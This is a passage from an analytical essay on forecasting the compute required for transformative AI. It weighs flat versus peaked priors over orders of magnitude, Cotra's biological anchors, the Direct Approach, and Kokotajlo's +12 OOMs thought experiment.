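The first digits of real-world numbers are evidence against a uniform distribution over raw quantities, but very weak evidence about whether a distribution over OOMs has a peak. In many collections of numbers that span several OOMs, such as the populations of towns, about 30% of the entries begin with the digit 1. A log-uniform distribution over whole factors of ten predicts this, because the step from 1 to 2 covers 30% of a factor of ten on a log scale. Nearly any broad, smooth distribution over OOMs predicts it too. The bell curve centred on +10 OOMs does so almost exactly, though it gives the first 4 OOMs only 2% of its probability.

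### Does a bound from evolution say anything about neural networks?

The critic found it implausible that 4 more orders of magnitude of compute would give a method derived from brute-force evolution a 20% chance of working, because brute-force evolution is far too weak at that scale. If something did work there, the critic expected it to be a scaled-up neural network, and a limit derived from evolution need not apply to neural networks. Their improvement could level off, so that no amount of compute would be enough.

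As the defender pointed out, part of this objection misunderstands the 20%, which was for transformative AI by any method. The compute requirement is the smallest amount that suffices by some method, so an upper limit for one method is also an upper limit on the requirement. If neural networks would need 10⁵⁰ FLOP and brute-force evolution would need 10⁴³, the requirement is at most 10⁴³.

The rest of the objection is harder to answer. Suppose neural networks are the only method that could produce transformative AI within the next 4 OOMs. Then a forecaster's credence in those OOMs should depend on what they know about neural networks. But if a new calculation raised the estimate of the compute needed to repeat evolution from 10⁴³ to 10⁶⁰ FLOP, a forecaster using a flat distribution from 10²³ FLOP to that estimate would lower their credence in the first 4 OOMs from 20% to 11%, even though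 nobody had learned anything about neural networks.

The defender partly answered the objection by arguing that plausible extrapolations from machine learning already spanned much of the range up to 10⁴⁰, so the evolutionary limit and the neural-network estimates were related. A higher limit would make it more plausible that those estimates were too low. That's reasonable, but it relies on evidence about neural networks, and a forecaster who has such evidence should probably use it directly. The objection succeeds against anyone who treats 20% as a finding about neural networks, but it is weaker against the claim that someone who knows only the two limits should start at 20%.

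The critic also argued that, if the smaller model has failed, going from 10¹¹ parameters to 10¹⁶ is much more likely to succeed than going from 10²⁶ to 10³¹. The defender doubted this, but remarked in passing that an unknown number is generally much more likely to lie between 10¹¹ and 10¹⁶ than between 10²⁶ and 10³¹, just as it is more likely to lie between 11 and 16 than between 26 and 31.

This remark seems to conflict with the defender's rule. Both intervals cover 5 OOMs, so a distribution that is flat per OOM over a range containing both gives them the same credence. Giving the lower interval more credence means that credence per OOM falls as the exponent grows. The two positions are compatible if the flat rule is for people who have been given firm limits and the preference for small exponents is for people who have not, but the defender did not say this explicitly.

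### Do known algorithms behave this way?

The critic also argued that the compute needed to solve a problem isn't spread evenly between the amount a compute-heavy method uses and an amount too small for any method to work. Computer scientists know the minimum compute that some simple tasks require and can compare it with what the obvious approach uses. The critic had no sense that these comparisons show an even spread.

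For example, a program that sorts ten billion items has to read them all, which takes at least 10¹⁰ steps. Comparing each item with every other takes about 10²⁰. A person who knew only these two figures and spread credence evenly over the orders of magnitude between them would have a median estimate of 10¹⁵ steps. Good sorting methods need about 3 × 10¹¹, and no method based on comparisons can do much better. The flat distribution puts 15% of its credence at or below that number, so the true answer is on the low side but not very surprising.

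Reading the entries of two tables of numbers, each with a million rows and columns, takes about 10¹² steps, and multiplying the tables by the schoolbook method takes about 10¹⁸, so the flat guess has its median at 10¹⁵. Strassen's method, which programmers use, needs roughly 10^16.8 steps, which is above that median. Methods that scale much better exist in theory, but their fixed overhead is too large for them to be practical.

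Two cases can't settle the matter, nor could ten chosen to make a point, because the rule concerns how often the answer falls in each part of the range across many problems. A fair test would collect problems without regard to the outcome, record the limits people believed before the best method was found, and check whether the answers were spread evenly. Neither commenter had such a collection. The defender's impression was that reductions as large as that from 10⁴⁰ to 10³⁰ operations are routine at this scale, mainly in classical problems such as those about networks. Machine learning seemed similar to the defender, though with far less data and less clear-cut examples.

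The critic's most informative point was that, although programmers often save a factor of ten by improving an existing algorithm, saving a factor of 10¹⁰ nearly always requires a different class of algorithm. We can then infer little about the compute the new algorithm needs from the compute the old one needed. For example, we would learn no more about an unrelated method at 10³⁰ operations from knowing that brute-force evolution takes 10⁴³ than from knowing that it takes 10⁷⁰.

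If this is right, credence should be concentrated in clumps, with one just below 10⁴³ for improved versions of evolution and others around the amounts of compute that rival methods need. A forecaster who can't say where the other clumps are might still arrive at a nearly flat distribution by averaging over their possible positions. The defender replied that the compute one algorithm needs often helps predict how much even a very different one needs, and that a slow method at least shows the problem can be solved. The second point is hard to dispute, but it supports an upper limit more than any particular distribution below that limit.

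### When the exponent itself has no known scale

The defender volunteered an exception to the rule. Suppose a task is possible with 2^(2^100) FLOP and impossible with 2^(2^10). Spreading credence evenly over factors of ten or doublings puts the median near 2^(2^99), because half the doublings in the range lie above that point. The defender would guess something nearer 2^(2^50). With numbers like these, it seems sensible to spread credence evenly over the exponent's exponent, which runs from 10 to 100 and has its midpoint at 55.

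It is hard to disagree with this, but it is then unclear where the exception starts. A person can treat 10²³ and 10⁴³ in the same way and give equal credence to every doubling of the exponent between 23 and 43. The table compares the results.

| Credence spread evenly over | Median requirement | Credence between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 5 × 10⁴² FLOP | about 10⁻¹⁶ |
| factors of ten | 10³³ FLOP | 20% |
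| doublings of the exponent, counting in FLOP | 10^31.4 FLOP | 26% |
| doublings of the exponent, counting in petaFLOP/s-days | 10^28.3 FLOP | 41% |

The last two rows apply the same method to the same range but give different results, because the exponent runs from 23 to 43 in one unit and from about 3 to 23 in the other. So the argument from units favours factors of ten over doublings of the exponent. A forecaster who wants to use doublings of the exponent has to pick a unit first, and nothing about the problem makes one FLOP the natural choice.

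Today's largest training run might be a more natural unit. The exponent is then x, the number of OOMs still needed, and a forecaster can claim ignorance of the scale of x as easily as of the scale of C. Counting x in doublings instead of factors of ten makes every value 3.3 times as large. If this change of unit shouldn't matter either, the earlier algebra applies to x unchanged and gives a density per OOM proportional to 1/x. This distribution is log-uniform in the number of OOMs and puts far more credence on the first 4 than the flat distribution does.

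### The cube factory

Bas van Fraassen devised the standard philosophical example of this difficulty. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and nobody outside knows anything else about them. Three people with this same information can all apply the principle of indifference and still disagree about the probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a metre. Someone who is indifferent over lengths answers 50%. A cube with half-metre sides has faces of a quarter of a square metre, and the largest possible face is one square metre, so someone who is indifferent over areas answers 25%. Someone who is indifferent over volumes answers 12.5%.

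Joseph Bertrand had found a geometric version in the nineteenth century. He asked how likely a random chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle, is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. If the chord joins two random points on the circle, the answer is one third. Choosing its distance from the centre at random, up to the radius, gives one half. Choosing its midpoint at random inside the circle gives one quarter.

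Compute forecasts have the same problem. A forecaster can describe the same ignorance as not knowing the number of FLOP, the exponent, or the number of OOMs still needed. Indifference under these descriptions gives the first 4 OOMs a credence of practically zero, 20%, and 46% or more, respectively. A forecaster who defends the flat distribution by saying "I have no idea" therefore still has to explain why indifference should apply to factors of ten.

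### Choosing the description by symmetry

Jaynes asked which changes would leave the problem unchanged, an approach he described as "indifference between problems, rather than indifference between events". Bertrand's puzzle does not specify the circle's exact size or position, so the answer should stay the same if somebody moves the circle slightly or makes it a little smaller while the lines keep falling as before. Only the version with a random distance from the centre meets this condition, so the answer is one half.

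The same approach partly solves the cube factory puzzle. A log-uniform distribution over lengths is also log-uniform over areas and volumes, for the reason Jeffreys gave about powers, so the three people now agree. If the sides run from one centimetre to one metre, the chance of a side no longer than half a metre is 85% under all three descriptions. But a log-uniform distribution needs a lower limit above zero, and the original puzzle allowed arbitrarily short sides, so somebody has to choose a limit that the puzzle didn't supply. With a lower limit of one millimetre the answer becomes 90%, and it approaches 100% as the limit shrinks.

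Jeffreys's rule gives consistent answers when C is raised to a power, but not when C is replaced by its logarithm. No other rule is consistent under every change of description either. Jaynes accepted this, and thought people should look for the changes that leave their own problem equivalent, which depend on what they know.

Jaynes gives the example of a jar of an unlabelled chemical. After seeing one sample dissolve in water, most people would be nearly sure that the next will too. But if they had started with a uniform distribution over the chance of dissolving, they would give the next sample only a two-thirds probability of dissolving. Jaynes derived a different starting distribution, which concentrates credence near 0% and 100%, and showed that the uniform one suits somebody who has already seen one sample dissolve and one fail to. So two distributions that both look like ignorance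 can represent different states of knowledge.

If x is the number of orders of magnitude of compute still needed, the choice between a flat density over x and one proportional to 1/x depends on whether today's level is a meaningful reference point. If today's level is only the point below which the requirement has been ruled out, then shifting the scale by a factor of ten changes nothing important, and the density should be flat. If the requirement is best thought of as a distance from today's level, then multiplying that distance by a constant should change nothing important, and the density should fall as 1/x.

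The case for the flat density seems stronger. With algorithms held fixed, the compute needed to train a transformative system can't depend on how much xAI chose to use for Grok 4. Yet a distribution proportional to 1/x concentrates its credence just above the current frontier, wherever that is. Suppose a forecaster had used it when GPT-3 was the largest known model, with a cut-off of 0.1 OOMs and an upper end of 5 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP. Ignoring algorithmic progress, they would have given a 64% chance that the requirement was no higher than Grok 4's compute, compared with 14% under a flat distribution over the same range.

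A forecaster can also arrive at a roughly flat distribution per OOM without thinking about units of compute. Scores on Ho and colleagues' capability scale rise roughly with the logarithm of compute, so a forecaster who has no idea which score marks the threshold, and spreads credence evenly over the possible scores, also spreads it roughly evenly over OOMs. This result depends on the scale, since a different way of scoring the same models could stretch or compress the upper end.

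Neither argument is a proof. In Jaynes's examples, a full set of symmetries determines the distribution completely, but the compute requirement has no exact symmetry of this kind. It has a few reference points, and people dispute their relevance.

### Using several distributions at once

A forecaster who can't tell which description is right can also keep several distributions instead of choosing one, and report the range of answers. If these are the flat distribution and both versions of the distribution that is log-uniform in the number of OOMs, the credence in the first 4 OOMs is "between 20% and 70%".

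This is sometimes enough for a decision. The three distributions give a 12%, 29% and 60% chance of transformative AI from the Apollo-scale run. If a government would want a certain precaution in place when that chance is above 5%, it doesn't need to settle which distribution is best, because all three estimates are above 5%. If its threshold were 30%, the three distributions together wouldn't be enough to decide, because only one estimate is above 30%.

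It is hard to decide which distributions belong in the set. Adding the bell curve centred on +10 OOMs lowers the bottom of the range for the Apollo-scale run to 0.5%, and adding uniformity in raw compute lowers it practically to zero. A set that includes every distribution gives a range from 0% to 100%, and no ordinary evidence will narrow it, because some distributions in the set will always be too concentrated for the evidence to shift much. To get a useful range, the forecaster has to leave some distributions out and explain why. Those explanations tend to be the same symmetry arguments that the set was supposed to make unnecessary.

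### Treating the flat distribution as a starting point

The defender in the debate over Cotra's report offered the flat distribution as a first guess, to be improved as soon as other evidence came in. This is a more modest claim than the full argument from ignorance, and it makes the objections about description less pressing if the evidence is strong enough for different starting points to lead to similar conclusions.

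If a piece of evidence is ten times as likely when the requirement lies within the first 4 OOMs as when it lies beyond them, it multiplies the odds on those OOMs by ten. Equally strong evidence in the other direction divides the odds by ten.

| Starting distribution over 20 OOMs | First 4 OOMs at the start | After tenfold evidence for them | After tenfold evidence against them |
|---|---|---|---|
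| Flat per OOM | 20% | 71% | 2% |
| Log-uniform in the number of OOMs, cut-off 1 | 46% | 90% | 8% |
| Log-uniform in the number of OOMs, cut-off 0.1 | 70% | 96% | 19% |
| Uniform in raw compute | about 10⁻¹⁶ | about 10⁻¹⁵ | about 10⁻¹⁷ |

A likelihood ratio of 10 is strong evidence by the standards of this subject, but the first three rows still differ a good deal after it, especially if the evidence counts against a small scale-up. A ratio of 100 would bring the flat distribution to 96% and the next row to 99%, which is close enough for most purposes. A distribution uniform in raw compute would need stronger evidence than anyone will ever have to reach similar figures. This is a good practical reason to reject it even as a starting point, whatever one thinks about symmetry.

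The flat distribution is therefore a defensible starting point for someone who knows two distant limits and little else. If those limits are 20 OOMs apart, it assigns 20% to any 4-OOM range between them. The argument from units is a good reason to prefer it to a uniform distribution over raw compute, and a somewhat weaker reason to prefer it to a distribution that favours small scale-ups. The argument is no reason to keep the distribution flat once a forecaster has evidence that some amounts of compute are more plausible than others.

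## When evidence puts a peak in the distribution

The best-known evidence of this kind comes from biology. Researchers can estimate how much compute might be enough to train a transformative system from how much computation a human brain performs each second, how long a person takes to grow up, and the hundreds of millions of years evolution took to produce the brain. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) derived six such estimates, which she called anchors. She put a distribution around each and combined the six, weighting each by how plausible she found it.

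### Six anchors and their weights

Three of the anchors assume that a transformative model would be a much larger version of the neural networks of 2020. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and she added one OOM to allow for the limits of 2020 designs. From the usual ratio of computation to parameters, she then got a model with about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The training compute is

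F × H × K × P^α,

where F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, meaning the processing that corresponds to one second of human thought. P is the number of parameters, K × P^α is the number of training examples, and H is the horizon, the number of subjective seconds that each example takes. With α at about 0.8, a model of this size needs roughly 10¹³ examples.

The horizon was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. A model learning to predict the next word can be scored almost immediately, but one learning how to master a new profession might need months or years of experience before anyone can judge the result. Cotra considered horizons from one second to 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years), divided this range into three bands of 3 OOMs each, and used a log-uniform distribution within each band.

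The other three anchors use different biological quantities:

- The genome anchor keeps the brain's computation per second but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸. Its horizon is 1 to 32 years.
- The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by 10⁹ seconds of growing up, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this by 3 OOMs, mainly because AI models need far more data than people do.
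- The evolution anchor covers all the nervous systems that have existed since the first neurons. About 10¹⁶ seconds at 10²⁵ FLOP per second gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Each weight in the table is the probability that the smallest workable training run needs roughly as much compute as its anchor predicts. All the figures assume 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Running total |
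|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 35% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 65% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 90% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% | 100% |

The lifetime anchor's median is 10²⁸ FLOP rather than 10²⁷ because Cotra reduced the credence in amounts of compute that companies could already afford. The running total of the anchors' weights passes 50% within the medium-horizon anchor, and the median of the mixture is near 10³⁵ FLOP.

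Cotra gave the lifetime anchor low weight for two main reasons. First, GPT-3 trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's model for the strategy game StarCraft II, on about 10,000 lifetimes of experience, but neither was close to transformative. Second, the anchor implied a good chance that somebody could have trained a transformative model in 2020 for between $30 million and $1 billion. Many companies could afford that, and Cotra thought that if it were possible, one of them would probably have done it already, or AI would at least have been adding far more economic value than it was.

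At the high end, Cotra put 90% on the evolution anchor's compute, or less, being enough. Training AlphaStar took less computation than all the world's nervous systems performed in one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons. Evolution was also wasteful, because its populations were larger than a search for intelligence required and luck often decided which animals survived. Cotra thought someone could reasonably put 25% on the requirement being above every anchor, but she did not see how anyone could defend 50%.

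Cotra's weights on the three neural-network horizons are closer to even than they look in the table. They come to about 7%, 10% and 5% per OOM of horizon for short, medium and long horizons. A forecaster with no view on the horizon would spread the same 65% evenly, at about 7% per OOM. The mixture therefore has a peak partly because Cotra thought medium horizons somewhat more likely, and partly because the genome anchor falls in the same region.

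### How far the anchors move a flat distribution

One commenter on the report was puzzled that Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% weight, since she had already raised the anchor by 3 OOMs to make it more realistic. As a baseline, the commenter took evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP as a loose upper limit and divided 85% of the credence evenly among the OOMs between the compute of the time and that limit. If the range starts at about 10²⁴ FLOP, it covers 17 OOMs, and each gets 5%. The region around the lifetime anchor covers about 5 OOMs, so it gets 25%, five times Cotra's weight.

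This comparison exaggerates the disagreement, because the lifetime anchor isn't the only one that gives some probability to a small requirement. The short-horizon anchor has a median of 10³¹ FLOP, but it also has a wide spread and four times the lifetime anchor's weight. A rough reconstruction treats each anchor as a bell curve over orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of 3 or 4 and the low end reduced as Cotra did, although her curves have different widths and some are lopsided. This puts about 10% of the credence below 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly half of it from the short-horizon anchor. On this estimate, the two probabilities to compare are about 10% and 25%.

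The reconstructed mixture is also fairly flat. Its density is about 3% per OOM near 10²⁸ FLOP, 7% or 8% near 10³⁴, and 5% near 10³⁸, compared with the commenter's baseline of 5% throughout. All this evidence from biology changes the credence in a typical OOM by less than a factor of two, though the changes add up over several OOMs.

Another commenter saw no reason to spread the credence evenly. They argued that the credence for brute-force evolution should form a bell curve around the amount of compute evolution would need, and that any credence elsewhere has to come from a competing hypothesis. For example, a simulated evolution with only 10 to 100 creatures has a chance of success much closer to zero than to 4%.

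The first commenter agreed about brute-force evolution. They had meant the even spread as a first guess for all strategies together, and thought it would be better to list the strategies and give each a bell curve, which is roughly what Cotra did. But they worried that such a distribution can be no more trustworthy than the list, and that nobody knows whether the list is complete.

An incomplete list of methods also tends to make the estimated compute requirement too high, because adding a method can lower the requirement but never raise it. Cotra's spare 10% doesn't correct for this, since it covers only requirements above the evolution anchor. She partly guarded against the problem by counting an anchor as correct whenever the requirement fell in its range, whatever the method. But her weights still depend on the methods she had in mind when she judged how plausible each range was.

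A forecaster can combine the two approaches by reserving some credence for methods nobody has thought of and spreading that credence evenly. With 70% on the reconstructed mixture and 30% on the flat baseline, the credence below 10²⁹ FLOP is about 15%.

### Estimating the requirement from language models

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, had a different complaint about Cotra's approach, that it is hard to test because it has many free variables and predicts little about the systems that come before human-level AI. Cotra did make one such test, of the genome anchor. She supposed that a model would need to be at least a tenth the size of a mouse brain to learn new video games as well as a person does. If the genome anchor were right, training a model of that size to do so would have cost only about $2.25 million in 2020. Nobody had trained one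 despite various attempts, which she counted as evidence against the anchor.

Barnett and Besiroglu's alternative, the Direct Approach, starts from measurements of language models. Its main assumption is that if an expert can't tell a model's work from a human's, the model is at least as competent as the human. It then estimates how much compute it takes to train a model whose writing could fool an expert over a long enough text.

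A language model reads text in pieces called tokens and predicts each one from those before it. Its loss measures how poor the predictions are. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the loss follows a simple formula,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with perfect predictions, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the excess loss, which shrinks as the model and its training data grow.

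The excess loss is also the average evidence each token provides that a machine wrote the text. An ideal judge could add up this evidence, token by token, until reaching a chosen level of confidence. If the excess loss halves, the judge needs twice as much text. Human judges need more text than an ideal judge, so the Direct Approach multiplies the length by a slowdown factor.

Epoch AI's central values are 306 for A, 411 for B, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, with a slowdown factor of 53. For a judge who wants to be 90% confident, they give roughly these results:

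| Training compute (FLOP) | Excess loss per token | Ideal judge needs | Human judge needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 0.14 | 13 tokens | 700 tokens, about a page |
| 10³⁰ | 0.023 | 75 tokens | 4,000 tokens, about six pages |
| 10³⁵ | 0.004 | 440 tokens | 23,000 tokens, about four scientific papers |

Epoch AI thought AI would probably be transformative once it could produce scientific work that experts couldn't tell from human work. A typical paper has about 5,600 tokens, but Epoch AI put 80% of its credence on a required length between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens. The middle of that range on a log scale is about 21,000, so the central estimate of the compute needed is near 10³⁵ FLOP, close to the median of Cotra's mixture.

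The agreement isn't strong confirmation, because Cotra estimated the actual requirement with 2020 algorithms, while the Direct Approach gives an upper bound with 2022 algorithms. The Direct Approach's answer also depends heavily on guesses. With these values, doubling the length of text raises the compute requirement by about 2 OOMs, and a tenfold increase raises it by 6.5. In Epoch AI's internal poll, the slowdown factor was between about 10 and 290, with 15% of the credence below that range and 15% above. The two ends of that range give requirements more than 9 OOMs apart.

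Experiments could narrow this down. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed showing volunteers a text one word at a time and asking them to stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. Comparing the volunteers with an ideal judge would measure the slowdown factor. Researchers could also apply the method to chess or Go and compare the predicted compute with the amount developers needed.

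### From an upper bound to a central estimate

The Direct Approach gives an upper bound because a system can do a job well without doing it the way a person would. For example, a Go program can beat every human player while playing moves that no human would choose. The bound is uncertain because it relies on extending the scaling law about ten orders of magnitude beyond the training runs of 2023, and because Hoffmann and colleagues measured that law on general internet text, not scientific writing.

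One of Epoch AI's two adjustments reduced the credence on low compute requirements. The raw distribution gave some credence to requirements below 10²⁵ FLOP, which training runs had already reached without producing transformative AI. Removing only the part below 10²⁵ would have made the density jump from zero to its normal level at that point. Barnett and Besiroglu thought this was unnatural, since most people would also become more doubtful about amounts slightly above 10²⁵. They used a gradual adjustment that lowered the density there as well.

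The second adjustment turned the upper bound into something closer to a central estimate. Epoch AI multiplied every requirement's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, in OOMs, by 5/7, so a requirement of 10³² FLOP became 10³⁰ and one of 10³⁹ became 10³⁵. The correction grows with distance, which makes sense if the largest estimates overshoot the most. Epoch AI thought the bound was unlikely to be more than a few OOMs too high if today's kind of language model remains the dominant approach, but that judgment does not imply a fraction of exactly 5/7.

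Such a correction can matter as much as the choice of shape. If the original distribution had been flat from 10²⁵ to 10⁴⁵ FLOP, the rescaling would have moved its upper end to about 10³⁹ FLOP and raised the credence in the first 4 OOMs from 20% to 28%, without any new evidence about small scale-ups.

### A bell curve and a flat distribution with the same centre

Applying the same correction to a central estimate of 10³⁵ FLOP gives about 10³². Barnett's own estimate in 2023 was also centred on 10³² FLOP, using that year's algorithms, with a standard deviation of about 3 OOMs. If this is a bell curve, its credence between 10²⁵ and 10²⁹ FLOP, given that the requirement is above 10²⁵, is

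(Φ(−1) − Φ(−7/3))/(1 − Φ(−7/3)),

or about 15%.

A flat distribution with standard deviation s is s√12 wide. With a standard deviation of 3 OOMs, it is 10.4 OOMs wide, so one with Barnett's centre runs from 10^26.8 to 10^37.2 FLOP. The table also includes a flat distribution that has the same centre but starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, so it is 14 OOMs wide.

| Credence that the requirement is above 10²⁵ FLOP and at most | Bell curve | Flat, same standard deviation | Flat from 10²⁵ to 10³⁹ |
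|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 1% | 0% | 7% |
| 10²⁷ | 4% | 2% | 14% |
| 10²⁸ | 8% | 12% | 21% |
| 10²⁹ | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| 10³² | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Replacing the bell curve with a flat distribution of the same standard deviation raises the credence in the first 4 OOMs by less than half. It lowers the credence in the first 2 OOMs, because little of the flat distribution lies in that range. The larger effect in the last column comes partly from widening the distribution until it reaches the compute of existing training runs.

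The location of the peak matters more. One of Barnett's critics thought the most likely requirement was about 4 OOMs above GPT-4's training compute, partly because imitating people seemed an inefficient way to train powerful AI. If the bell curve were centred there, at 10^29.3 FLOP, with the same standard deviation, the credence that the requirement falls within those 4 OOMs would rise from 15% to 42%.

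Part of this disagreement was about units. The critic described 4 OOMs as two jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Barnett answered that he was counting effective compute, in which each jump was plausibly closer to 3 OOMs. Two such jumps would be about 6 OOMs, within an OOM of his estimate.

### How a broad distribution can still give a low probability

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, were very uncertain about compute but still estimated only a 0.4% probability that AI would be doing nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They listed ten conditions, estimated the probability of each given that the earlier ones held, and multiplied the results. They gave 16% to the condition that running an AI equivalent to a human worker costs less than $25 an hour.

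This condition concerns the compute needed to run a system rather than train it, but the estimate works much like a requirement distribution. It starts by putting the human brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, about 5 OOMs above Cotra's figure. Three of those OOMs come from an experiment that needed about a thousand artificial neurons to imitate one real neuron. The other two come from counting the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, since neurons fire about once a second on average but can fire about a hundred times a second.

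They then estimated the cost by assuming that an Nvidia H100 chip, which does about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, would rent for $2.50 an hour at scale. At 10²¹ FLOP per second, one brain's worth of computing would cost $2.5 million an hour, which is 100,000 times too much. They expected hardware to become 10 to 100 times cheaper for the same work, so to be cheap enough, the AI could use at most about a thousandth of the brain's computation.

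They had little idea how much compute transformative AI would need. They put 80% on the requirement being within 4 orders of magnitude of the brain's compute in either direction, and 20% on the tails. They also observed that a flat distribution over ten possibilities, from 100,000 times the brain's compute down to a ten-thousandth of it, would put 20% on the two lowest.

A simplified version of the calculation comes very close to their 16%. It spreads the 80% evenly over the 8 OOMs around the brain, 10% to each, and puts 10% in each tail. The chip-price trend they cite would make hardware about 38 times cheaper, a gain of 1.6 OOMs, so the AI must use at least 3.4 OOMs less computation than the brain. The lower tail contributes 10%, and the range between 3.4 and 4 OOMs below the brain contributes another 6%.

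The probability is low because this broad distribution is centred on a high estimate of the brain's compute. If the brain instead performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, the figure Cotra used for a transformative model, an equivalent AI would need ten H100 chips and would already cost $25 an hour. Centring the distribution there, with the same spread and the same progress in hardware, would raise the probability of meeting the cost condition to about 66%. The dispute over neurons affects the probability far more than the choice between a flat and a peaked distribution.

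However, replacing 16% with 66% and leaving the other nine probabilities alone would raise the overall forecast from 0.4% to only about 1.7%. Most of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's pessimism comes from those other conditions, such as finding the right algorithms, building cheap robots and avoiding wars.

A larger estimate of the brain's computation would raise Cotra's training requirements even more. A model that does more computation per second would also have more parameters, and so would need more training examples. She estimates that each extra OOM of computation per second adds about 2 OOMs of training compute. Raising the brain figure by 5 OOMs would raise the neural-network anchors by about 10 OOMs, which would put the medium-horizon median well above the evolution anchor's current 10⁴¹ FLOP.

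### Whether biology constrains the first transformative system

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that the amount of computation brains or evolution used has no bearing on how much the first artificial general intelligence will need. His reasons are that machines usually do things differently from living creatures, and that people have rarely predicted a technology's arrival correctly from the date when some basic measure would match its biological counterpart.

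Defenders of the anchors have offered aeroplanes as an example of the method working. The power-to-weight ratio of engines kept rising, and powered flight arrived at about the time it matched that of bird muscle. A critic replied that the match was off by a factor of ten and that nobody had used it to make a prediction beforehand. One defender answered that getting within a factor of ten would be excellent for a forecast of transformative AI. That's true, but one example chosen after the fact is weak evidence that the method works in general.

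Barnett gave a different reason to use the brain as a reference point, at least for the compute needed to run a model. From his estimate of 10³² FLOP for training and the usual relation between training and running compute, he calculated that the model would use 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP for each step of output. This is close to common estimates of what the brain does in a second, although he reached it mostly from measurements of language models. The comparison assumes one step of output is comparable to one second of thought, which he also considered uncertain.

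Yudkowsky's objection seems stronger against the peaks than against the upper end of the distribution. To use the evolution anchor as an upper limit, a forecaster only has to believe that people could do at least as well as a blind process that already succeeded once. A peak at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP also requires believing that transformative models will do about as much computation per second as the brain, have about as many parameters as existing designs imply, and need training examples that last hours or days.

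Rejecting the anchors could shorten the forecast timeline. A forecaster who keeps only the evolutionary limit as evidence might return to the commenter's flat baseline. Their credence that transformative AI needs less than 10²⁹ FLOP would then rise from about 10% to 25%.

Modellers still use Cotra's figures, but not always her full range. The range in *GATE* starts at 10³³ FLOP, which is above the medians of both the lifetime and the short-horizon anchors. About a third of the credence in the reconstructed mixture also falls below that limit. A model that starts there therefore leaves out most of the cases in which Cotra thought a relatively small scale-up would be enough.

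One of her other inputs now looks too pessimistic. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues later estimated a halving time of 8.4 months for language models. Over the six years since her report, her rate lowers a median of 10^35 FLOP to about 10^34.3, which is 7.6 OOMs above Grok 4's training compute. The faster rate lowers it to about 10^32.4, or 5.7 OOMs above Grok 4. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most algorithmic gains depend on scale, neither rate applies to the whole distribution.

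## Whether a bound far away should raise credence in nearer scale-ups

About half of Cotra's distribution lies below 10³⁵ FLOP, roughly a trillion times what the largest training runs used in 2020. Hardly anyone expects a run of that size soon, but the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that opinions about whether it would be enough for transformative AI are very relevant to the next decade. He reasoned that if 10³⁵ FLOP would almost certainly be enough, then much smaller amounts are also more likely to be enough.

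Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, asks readers to imagine that a fairy visits Earth in 2016 and makes computers 12 OOMs faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. AI researchers then work for five years with the same ideas they had in reality. DeepMind trains its StarCraft player with 10³⁵ FLOP instead of 10²³, and students with laptops also have a trillion times more compute. Kokotajlo asks how likely transformative AI is to appear by the end of 2020 in this scenario. He intends the answer to equal the reader's credence that transformative AI requires at most 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

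People in this debate count OOMs from about 10²³ FLOP, so +6 means 10²⁹ FLOP and +12 means 10³⁵. Those amounts are 2.3 and 8.3 OOMs above Grok 4's training compute.

One commenter on the post thought its main contribution was to reverse the usual question. Forecasters normally imagine a technology and ask how much compute it would need, which assumes the technology would be a sensible use of that compute. Someone who starts with the compute and asks what people could build with it may notice easier ways to get the same result.

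### Five projects with a trillion times more compute

Kokotajlo describes five things that people might build:

- OmegaStar is a game-playing network like AlphaStar, but the size of a human brain, which trains on the 30,000 games in the Steam online store and on predicting the text of the internet.
- Amp(GPT-7) is a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters whose copies split large tasks into small ones and combine the results, while developers run thousands of these bureaucracies and keep the best.
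- Crystal Nights reruns evolution in a planet-sized virtual world with rules that favour intelligence.
- Skunkworks designs machines by simulating many variants in great detail and improving the best ones over a thousand generations.
- Neuromorph simulates a scanned human brain, fills in the unknown details at random, and searches through ten billion simulated brain-years for a version that becomes intelligent.

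Some of these projects fit the budget of 10³⁵ FLOP more easily than others. Cotra's figure for evolution is 10⁴¹ FLOP, so Crystal Nights would have to be a million times more efficient than evolution. Kokotajlo suggests gaining efficiency by starting with large-brained land animals and feeding the creatures that solve puzzles. For Amp(GPT-7), he budgets for 50,000 generations of bureaucracies, but a commenter pointed out that he counted each call to the model as a single token. If a call takes a thousand tokens, the budget covers only about a hundred generations.

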